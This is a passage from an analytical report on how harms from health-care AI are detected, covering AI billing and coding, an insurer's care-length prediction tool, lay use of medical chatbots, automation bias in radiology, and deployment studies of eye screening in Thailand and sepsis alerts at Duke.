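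The American Hospital Association adds that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics. This is plausible, but part of the association's evidence is circular. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. That index is calculated partly from hospitals' own diagnosis codes, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients' health stayed the same.

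The insurers' comparison with transfusions is also weaker than it looks, because doctors often treat mild anaemia with iron instead of blood. If hospitals used to record only severe cases and now record mild ones too, diagnoses would rise and transfusions would stay flat even if every diagnosis were correct.

Whaley said many of the newly recorded diagnoses were legitimate, but that some "clinically just don't really matter" and still raise the payment. In those cases the coding software meets its specification, and the people who pay for insurance are worse off. A false diagnosis is instead an ordinary software error or a fraud.

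Researchers could separate better recording from inflated recording with data that hospitals and insurers already hold:

| Evidence | If recording improved | If recording became inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests of patients newly coded as anaemic | Results meet the clinical definition | Many results do not |
| Independent review of random charts from before and after | Fewer missed diagnoses, and no more false ones | More false diagnoses |
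| Audio of the visit, where a scribe recorded it | The conversation supports the note | The note contains problems that nobody discussed or examined |
| Treatment, including iron and follow-up tests | Some newly coded patients get treatment they used to miss | Treatment does not change |

The last row would also show whether a true diagnosis was useful. To find out how much AI contributed, researchers would need to know when each hospital switched its software on. They could then compare hospitals as Topper and Ferrazares compared Chicago's police districts. Holmgren and colleagues recommend randomisation for scribes.

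### Insurers' software and the cost of the contest

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* reports that 84% of 93 insurers surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning for tasks such as deciding whether to approve care in advance. In late 2025, the chief financial officer of the insurer Centene said hospitals seemed better organised than insurers in using AI for coding. STAT's *Insurers say they’ll deploy more AI to combat ‘aggressive’ coding by hospitals* (2025) reported that insurers planned to catch up.

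Hospitals complain that insurers often make automatic cuts without considering the medical record, and often reverse them on appeal. If so, some of the insurers' savings come from hospitals that billed correctly but did not think an appeal was worth the cost. Whaley calls the contest an "administrative arms race" and points out that both sides' tools are expensive and have nothing to do with providing care.

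Employers, workers and taxpayers would eventually bear the losses through higher premiums and public spending, although none of these studies measured premiums. The public can't expect insurers' software to offset these losses. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects insurers' savings on administration to be "competed away over time".

### nH Predict and the end of rehabilitation

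In the spring of 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for his care themselves for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. Potter (2026) recounts the case as a critic of the industry in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

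A good estimate of this kind could still do harm. Suppose that similar patients need 20 days of care on average, but some need 12 and others 35. If the insurer uses the correct average and stops paying for everyone after day 20, a patient who needs 35 days has to pay for the last 15 or go without. England's exam grading had a similar flaw, since it could give a pupil the wrong grade even when the school's overall results were right.

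Potter, drawing on reporting by STAT, writes that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, set a target for 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would leave staff little room to follow a doctor who disagreed with the tool.

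Such a target would also make the tool hard to check. If staff end stays close to the predicted day, the predictions will match the records regardless of what the patients needed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues described the same problem for survival models.

The lawsuit is the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. Out of 10,000 denials, that means 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is likely below 90%, but it could still be high.

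Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative. In 2023 the plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers or reviewers therefore reversed at least 9.6% of all denials, and some of the denials that nobody appealed may also have been wrong. These figures cover all kinds of care, and both people and software made the decisions.

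A US Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). This before-and-after comparison has no control group. UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth to manage this care along with the nH Predict tool, and either could have raised denials. The insurer told the court that it uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. Comparing denial rates across these types of facility would help separate the tool's effect from a general change in policy.

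UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). That may be true in a narrow sense, but a doctor can sign every denial and still follow the tool's estimate if the organisation punishes staff for departing from it. This perverse incentive would displace the doctor's judgment, and requiring human review would not prevent that. A separate lawsuit alleges that another system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

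The case has moved slowly since the families filed it in November 2023. A judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's development, the savings it expected and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended when care should end. The company did not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. The documents may therefore show whether the 1% target existed without showing how accurate the tool's estimates are.

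In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). According to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to certify the case as a class action. They also argue that members overpaid for insurance because the company replaced the promised reviews with nH Predict, which would mean that even members who never had a claim denied lost money.

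nH Predict cannot yet be counted as a system that met its specification and still did harm. Its specification is fairly clear, but there is no public evidence that the tool met it, and UnitedHealth disputes how the tool is alleged to have caused harm. If the allegations are right, the harm was found late, since the tool had been in use for more than three years when STAT reported on it in March 2023.

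### Paying vendors from the savings

Since January 2026, technology companies in the WISeR programme have used AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. Under their contracts, the government pays them a share of the spending they avert.

Suppose a vendor keeps 10% of averted spending and reviews 100 requests for a $10,000 treatment, 20 of which are unnecessary. If it rejects exactly those 20, it earns $20,000. If it also rejects 10 patients who need the treatment, and none of them appeals, it earns $30,000. The payment rule rewards both kinds of rejection equally. A penalty for wrongful rejections could offset this, but only if someone checks the rejections that patients did not appeal.

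Savings would therefore be a poor measure of WISeR's success. Independent clinicians would need to review a random sample of denials, and researchers would need to follow the patients to see whether they got worse or had the treatment later.

### What buyers measured before adoption

Early evaluations of AI scribes mostly measured documentation time and burnout. UCSF first offered its doctors a scribe in August 2023 and began a broad rollout in March 2024, but Holmgren and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that little was known about how scribes affect revenue.

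Vendors had been more open about the effect on bills, and used it as a selling point before anyone published concerns about it. Wennberg and colleagues quote one company's claim that its scribe brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician per year, more than four times the UCSF figure. In July 2025 another company, Ambience Healthcare, was advertising that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". A hospital that tested for this effect would have counted higher revenue as a benefit, because the cost fell on insurers and their customers, who had no part in the decision to buy.

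Government inspectors had already warned that hospital bills shifted towards more severe diagnoses between 2014 and 2019, when human coders still did most of the work, and that many of the cases were vulnerable to improper payment. Anyone buying software to find more diagnoses could easily have inferred that it might make the problem worse. But the inspectors were not writing about AI, so their report does not count as a prediction of this harm.

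In December 2025, Dai and colleagues warned specifically about scribes, describing a coming "coding arms race". By then many large health systems were using scribes, and Cigna had been cutting codes for almost three months. To the extent that scribes have inflated bills, the harm was found late. Insurers and health care providers in a Peterson Health Technology Institute working group agree that coding intensity rose, particularly in 2025, but Axios reported that good data for that year did not yet exist.

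A pilot at one clinic could have measured part of the effect by comparing bills before and after the clinic adopted a scribe, and by having independent coders check the notes against the recordings. It would not have shown how insurers would respond, because no insurer rewrites its payment rules over a single clinic. Dai and colleagues suggest contracts that require the vendor to refund part of a hospital's money if insurers cut their payments.

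## Benchmarks, simulated users and laboratory experiments

Developers can learn something about how people will use a system before any clinic or court agrees to pilot it. They can test it on exam questions, have another program play the user, or ask volunteers to use it on invented cases. In 2024 researchers at Oxford used all three methods on the same task, so the methods' forecasts can be compared.

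### Chatbots as medical advisers

About one in six American adults asks an AI chatbot for health information at least once a month. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps in an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might plausibly involve.

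The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot running on one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, which produced 600 answers per group.

Nobody had written a formal specification for these models as medical advisers. The closest thing is their accuracy when given the full text of a scenario. They named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

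The paper's summary describes both results as no better than the control group's, but one was worse. The control group was about equally good at choosing an action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate at more than 40%.

Nobody in the experiment was ill, so it is not a documented case of harm. The chatbots also made no significant difference to the action people chose, which matters more than the name they gave the illness.

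### Where the information went missing

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. The models working alone had managed 95%. So about 26 percentage points disappeared before the chatbot mentioned the right condition, and at least another 34 disappeared between the conversation and the participant's answer. (The split is rough, because some participants may have thought of a condition that the chatbot never mentioned.)

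Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Even people who eventually give all the details may get worse answers if they spread them over several messages. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites research in which language models performed much worse when they received information this way than when they received it all at once.

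Participants also had trouble using what the chatbots told them. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been relevant about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

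Two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, advice that could be fatal. Only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleed, so there was some reason for the different advice, although Adam Mahdi, who leads the Oxford lab, told Science News that the reason for such differences is unknown. A doctor who heard the vaguer description would have asked how the headache started.

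*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after somebody has already turned the patient's problem into a clear description. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient proved to be the accepted one. In Zave and Jackson's terms, D included the false assumption that the user describes the important symptoms.

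### Would cheaper tests have predicted the result?

Developers often cite scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the three models the 236 MedQA questions that involved conditions from their ten scenarios. In all 30 pairings of a scenario with a model, the exam score was higher than participants' success rate at naming a condition. In 26 of them, it was also higher than their success rate at choosing an action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

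MedQA scores were too optimistic, and they did not even show which illnesses would cause the most trouble, because they were largely unrelated to how participants did. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned the brain bleed. With six questions, a model that is right 80% of the time will typically score from 64% to 96%. But the main problem is that an exam question includes the symptoms that matter, so it cannot test whether a worried person would mention them.

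Simulated patients seem better suited to this, because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models. They ran 300 such conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
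| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | over 40% | no significant difference from people with one |

Bean and colleagues concluded that simulation did not predict the failures they saw. This seems slightly harsh for the average score on naming conditions, where simulated patients lost 34 of the roughly 60 percentage points that people lost. A developer would have had some warning, but would probably have made the wrong decision, because the simulated score of 60.7% made the chatbots look better than a search engine when they were in fact worse.

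The simulation was also poor at predicting which cases people would get wrong. When choosing an action, simulated patients were either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while people's results varied much more. When simulated patients' accuracy was 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people's accuracy was only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' accuracy.

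One reason is that language models make easier customers than people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in a customer-service benchmark that normally uses a language model for the part. They compared these people with 31 simulated customers on 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of the details at the start and showed less real uncertainty. When the service agent made a mistake, they tended to try something else without complaining. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

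Zhou and colleagues scored each kind of behaviour by how closely its frequency matched. If people do something at rate *H* and the simulator does it at rate *M*, the score is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, if people express uncertainty in 20% of their messages and a simulator does so in 5%, the score is 100 × 2 × 5 / 25 = 40. The researchers averaged such scores with measures of whether the simulator's ratings and the resulting success rates were similar to those with real people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2, lower than most ordinary models.

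Simulated customers matched people more closely in success rates than in behaviour. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average, while its rates with two groups of people differed by about 8. A simulator may therefore be adequate for estimating how often an agent can change a flight. Patients are probably harder to simulate because they have to work out which details matter, and the Oxford scenarios deliberately included irrelevant ones.

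Researchers still often use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate chatbots that advise emergency patients, and it used the same model, GPT-5.2, to run the chatbot, play the patient and serve as an automated judge. Clinicians also rated some of the results, which was a sensible precaution because a judge and a patient built on the same model as the chatbot may share its blind spots.

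### Do newer models fix the problem?

The Oxford experiment ran from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4o. No one appears to have published a repeat with newer models and human participants. The closest is a Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared a chatbot with an ordinary internet search among 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be out yet.

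The 2024 models already named conditions 95% of the time on their own, so more medical knowledge cannot help much with that task, but asking better questions could help a great deal. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot designed to take a medical history, with 100 real clinic patients and no comparison group. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the patients.

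Results for *SymptomAI* (2026), a chatbot built on Google's Gemini, suggest that part of the gap remains. Gemini had the right diagnosis among its top five for 91.5% of 50 written cases, but the figure for SymptomAI was 72.6% in 1,228 free conversations with members of the public. The real cases may have been harder. The 72.6% measures what the chatbot suggested, so it is comparable to the 69% in the Oxford conversations, not to the 34.5% in people's final answers.

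Exam-style tests can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that in 52% of the emergency cases, which clinicians wrote for the test, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Another team then tested five other recent models on similar cases. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under the exam-style rules and 70.1% of the time when the questions resembled a patient's messages. Neither test involved human users.

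*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses real conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan rather than invented cases. It rates about one in five as high-risk and finds that safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded its models. This is the best evidence that the problem has persisted after GPT-4o, although such ratings cannot show what people did after reading the advice.

### Radiologists and planted errors

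Professionals can also fail to give a system good information. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. The operators made the right recommendation about a biopsy 69.8% of the time before they saw the software's output and 69.2% afterwards.

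Most experiments on medical images start with a finished scan, so they test only what people do with the software's output. Researchers plant errors in the software's suggestions and count how many readers accept them. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system was advising them. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

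| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not estimate the harm in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system did not exist. The suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the 40 images, and the figures compare right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice.

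In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the tool was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, they would get about 62% right with a tool that is wrong 30% of the time (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), and about 77% with one that is wrong 5% of the time. If they would get 70% right on their own, the tool would help only if its error rate were below about 16%. The same automation bias could therefore make a tool harmful or useful, depending on the tool's accuracy.

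AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, published in July 2026, in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers look at breast X-rays without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 of 60 test cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. But in cases where the tool had wrongly marked something, readers were more likely to reach the right answer with it (39%) than without it (21%).

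Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less carefully at the cancers the tool had missed, with fixations about 4% shorter. That seems too small a change to explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at the right spot but dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found that false alarms harmed mainly beginners' readings. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. A commercial AI tool raised at least one false alarm in half of the scans. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended follow-up MRI scans 9 times without the tool and 21 times with it. The three most experienced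 readers were equally sure with and without the tool.

Overall, the tool still helped readers, raising the share of aneurysms they found from 88% to 97% and cutting the average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. But Kim and colleagues chose scans to include correct findings and false alarms, not aneurysms that the software had missed. Many of their readers assumed that a commercial tool must be very good at catching aneurysms and worried little about misses. The Nottingham results suggest that trusting a tool not to miss anything is more dangerous than trusting its alarms.

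Written advice from language models can have similar effects. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions with a model's help. The researchers had not told them that some of the model's answers and citations would be wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but also accepted some of the wrong answers.

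### Volunteers and judges

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran similar experiments on the risk scores that American courts use before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked online volunteers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Even when the volunteers could see the score, their predictions were less accurate than the score, and they could not judge the accuracy of either their own predictions or the score. Seeing the score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

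In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 volunteers make simulated government decisions about pretrial release and loans. In the release decisions, seeing a risk score made the volunteers' predictions more accurate, so the score would have passed a test of accuracy alone. But it also made them give risk more weight, and the racial gap in detention grew.

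A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score. The judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, but they also drifted back towards their old habits over time. The volunteers in Green and Chen's experiments showed a similar racial difference. The experiments could not have revealed the drift, because people who take part in one session have no old habits to return to. The experiments also did not forecast what happened in Kentucky, since the state had already been using the scores for years.

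### From one session to months of work

The laboratory studies are good at detecting when people misread an output, trust it too much or fail to give the system what it needs. These are mostly harms from displaced judgment, and they can appear within minutes. Workflow disruption is harder to reproduce because a volunteer has no other patients waiting. Kim and colleagues could measure the 43 seconds saved on each scan, but not how a hospital would use that time. If managers then assigned each radiologist a third more scans, the time for careful checking would disappear.

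Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in most workplaces. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, so a radiologist using the software in practice would see a much higher share of normal scans, and probably more false alarms than true ones. Beginners might learn from this to ignore false alarms, or radiologists at every level might start ignoring the tool.

Volunteers in experiments rarely have anything to gain or lose from their answers. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said that in practice they would feel compelled to follow up a finding they did not believe, in case they were sued. The experiment could not measure how many unnecessary scans would result. A laboratory test of hospital coding software could show that coders accept its suggestions, but not how far a hospital would push the coders once each diagnosis brought in money.

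Experiments of one or two sessions also cannot detect a slow loss of skill like the one that may have affected the Polish colonoscopy doctors. Repeating the sessions over several months would help, though it would cost more and some volunteers would drop out.

Still, a basic test with human users is cheap. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although the researchers' time and the software would have cost more. A health service that plans to offer its patients a chatbot could run the same experiment on it before launch, and any failure found would count as foreseen. The Oxford study tested general-purpose chatbots only after millions of people had started asking them for medical advice.

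## Ethnography and interviews at the place of use

To learn how well a system works amid queues, slow internet connections and interruptions, researchers have to go where people use it.

### What an ethnographer does

An ethnographer in a clinic watches for hours and writes down who does what, in what order, with which equipment, and what happens when something goes wrong. She then asks staff why they work that way. Her notes are often most useful where they show how staff depart from the official procedure, because developers usually write specifications from that procedure.

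Turning notes into findings is slow. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu 2020), researchers labelled interview transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into themes, and stopped interviewing when further conversations raised nothing new. A finding from this kind of work is a pattern that recurs across people or places, with an explanation of its cause. For example, a finding might be that nurses put off calling doctors because they don't trust a score without other evidence. Interviews are a poor way to measure how often nurses do this.

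### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which may cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. The health ministry aimed to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients each year but was reaching fewer than half.

Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. They often saved up several weeks of normal-looking pictures before sending them, and the answers typically took another week or two. Google built a system to read the pictures on the spot. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), it was meant to match human specialists and give a result in under ten minutes. For safety, it would reject any picture too poor to read reliably.

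There was strong evidence that the system could read good pictures. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme. It caught 97% of the images that called for a referral, while the programme's own graders caught 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. Expert judges had mainly reviewed the images on which the system and the graders disagreed, which made both look more accurate than they were. Correcting for this lowered sensitivity to 86% for the system and 61% for the graders, leaving the system's lead about the same.

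The test also left out 4,595 of 29,943 images, or 15%, because the system, the grader or both judged them unreadable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warned that this might have inflated the results, and called for research on how camera operators would respond to immediate feedback about a poor picture. In a clinic, staff can't simply discard an unreadable image, because a patient is waiting for the result.

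For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. The visits began before a study of the system's accuracy in live use and continued during it.

The nurses had reasons to want the system. Most felt able to tell that an eye was abnormal but not how serious the problem was, and several hoped the software would back up their readings. Beede and colleagues quote one nurse as saying of the doctors, "They don't believe us."

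In use, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Under the study's original rules, a patient with an unreadable image had to see an eye specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. at a clinic that managed only ten screenings in two hours.

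A rough calculation shows how much the rejections could matter. About 12% of the 2019 images showed disease serious enough for a referral. Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients with that rate of disease, and the system cannot read the images of 21 of them.

- Among the 79 readable patients, it refers about 9 who have the disease and 3 who do not, if it performs as well as in the 2019 test.
- The clinic also has to refer all 21 unreadable patients, of whom 2 or 3 have the disease.

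The clinic sends 33 people to a specialist, and only about 12 of them need to go. The rejections account for most of the trips, though none of them counts as an error in an accuracy test that leaves out unreadable images. (If eye disease makes pictures harder to take, more of the 21 would need to go.)

In the 2019 study, experts reviewed a sample of images on which the system and a local grader disagreed about readability, and they sided with the system 71% of the time. The nurses' frustration therefore does not prove that the system was too strict about image quality. The threshold could have been sensible for reading eye images while the rule attached to it was bad for patients, and that rule could have been fixed without making the system more accurate.

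*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google's account of the work, reports that the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's medical records and referred only the patients who needed it. This spared patients unnecessary journeys, missed work and worry. The reviews took up some of the specialist time that the system was supposed to save, but in the example above the specialists would review 21 sets of images instead of 100.

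This is one of the clearest cases of a harm caught early. The system rejected poor images, as its designers intended, but some patients were worse off than under the old arrangement. The researchers changed the rule while only 11 clinics were involved. Slow internet connections at clinics were harder to fix, because changing the protocol could not speed them up.

Later results from Thailand confirmed the system's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, and the retina specialists who checked its work caught 84.8%. Specificity was 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unreadable images or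 poor eyesight as well as those with retinopathy.

In their commentary on these results, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the wider benefits, such as better use of specialists' time and more patients keeping their referral appointments, "implied but unproven". They also pointed out that a correctly referred patient might still find no specialist available.

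Google has since licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand, which aim to do six million screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. If the model still rejected a fifth of patients' pictures, 1.2 million of those screenings would end without a result from it. How clinics handle those patients will matter about as much as the model's accuracy on everyone else.

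### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. A team at Duke built the model, which is separate from Epic's. Every hour it estimates each patient's chance of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. It was meant to help more patients get the recommended tests and treatments on time. On emergency visits from March to August 2018, the model's AUC was 0.943.

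*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier warning system at Duke that fired more than 100 times a day for some patients. Staff cancelled 86% of its notifications, and patients' outcomes did not improve. The Sepsis Watch team therefore kept its alerts away from bedside staff. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team would watch the scores on a tablet and phone the emergency doctor about each patient who was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis.

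The team could estimate the work this would create. At the high-risk threshold, only 20% of flagged patients would develop sepsis, so a nurse would have to check five patients for every correct warning.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish did fieldwork at Duke before the launch. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Clinicians repeatedly brought up alarm fatigue. Doctors feared losing autonomy, and some worried that nurses would have to interpret the tool in ways they had not been trained to. The team knew that the tool's success depended on doctors' trust, but nobody knew how to earn that trust. The team also ran a three-month silent trial, which could test the model but not the phone calls.

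When the calls began, some doctors did not know what Sepsis Watch was, and one nurse recalled being asked whether it had to do with a lawsuit. Doctors also wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient, but its designers had not built it to give reasons. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

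So the nurses worked out ways to make the calls acceptable. Before phoning, they opened the patient's full record and read the notes, test results and medications. They began the call by mentioning something specific, such as an antibiotic the doctor had already ordered, to show that they had reviewed the case. Sometimes they waited to call until the record had more information. If a doctor was busy resuscitating someone, it could take an hour or two to get through.

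Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call this *repair work* in a study for the research institute Data & Society. A new system disrupts existing habits and lines of authority, and somebody has to repair them before the system can do any good. At Duke, nurses had to suggest a diagnosis to doctors who outranked them and often didn't know them, without seeming to tell the doctors how to do their job.

None of this work was in the plans. The design team had set out who would call whom and when, but Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses themselves came up with the idea of reviewing the patient's record. In Zave and Jackson's terms, "the doctor will take the call seriously" was an assumption in D, and the nurses made it true. By the time Sandhu described the official procedure in 2020, it included the record review.

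The hidden work matters to anyone who wants to copy the system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model with patient data from emergency departments at another health system. Such a test can show whether the model predicts sepsis there, but not whether the hospitals there have nurses with the time and tact to act on its predictions.

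The emergency doctors were less impressed than the nurses. Sandhu reports interviews with eight nurses and seven doctors, which began four months after the launch. The nurses praised the model's accuracy, while one doctor described every phone call as "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when he learned nothing new from it. Another said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call about an hour later. Doctors order these tests when they suspect an infection, so the call raised a suspicion he already had.

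The model's inputs may explain the doctors' complaint. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that these include actions doctors may take because they suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics. Including them made the model more accurate, but a prediction that rests on the doctor's own suspicion is of little use to that doctor, even though it counts as a success in the AUC. The complaint revealed a weakness that the accuracy figures could not show, although only an analysis of the records could establish how many calls were redundant.

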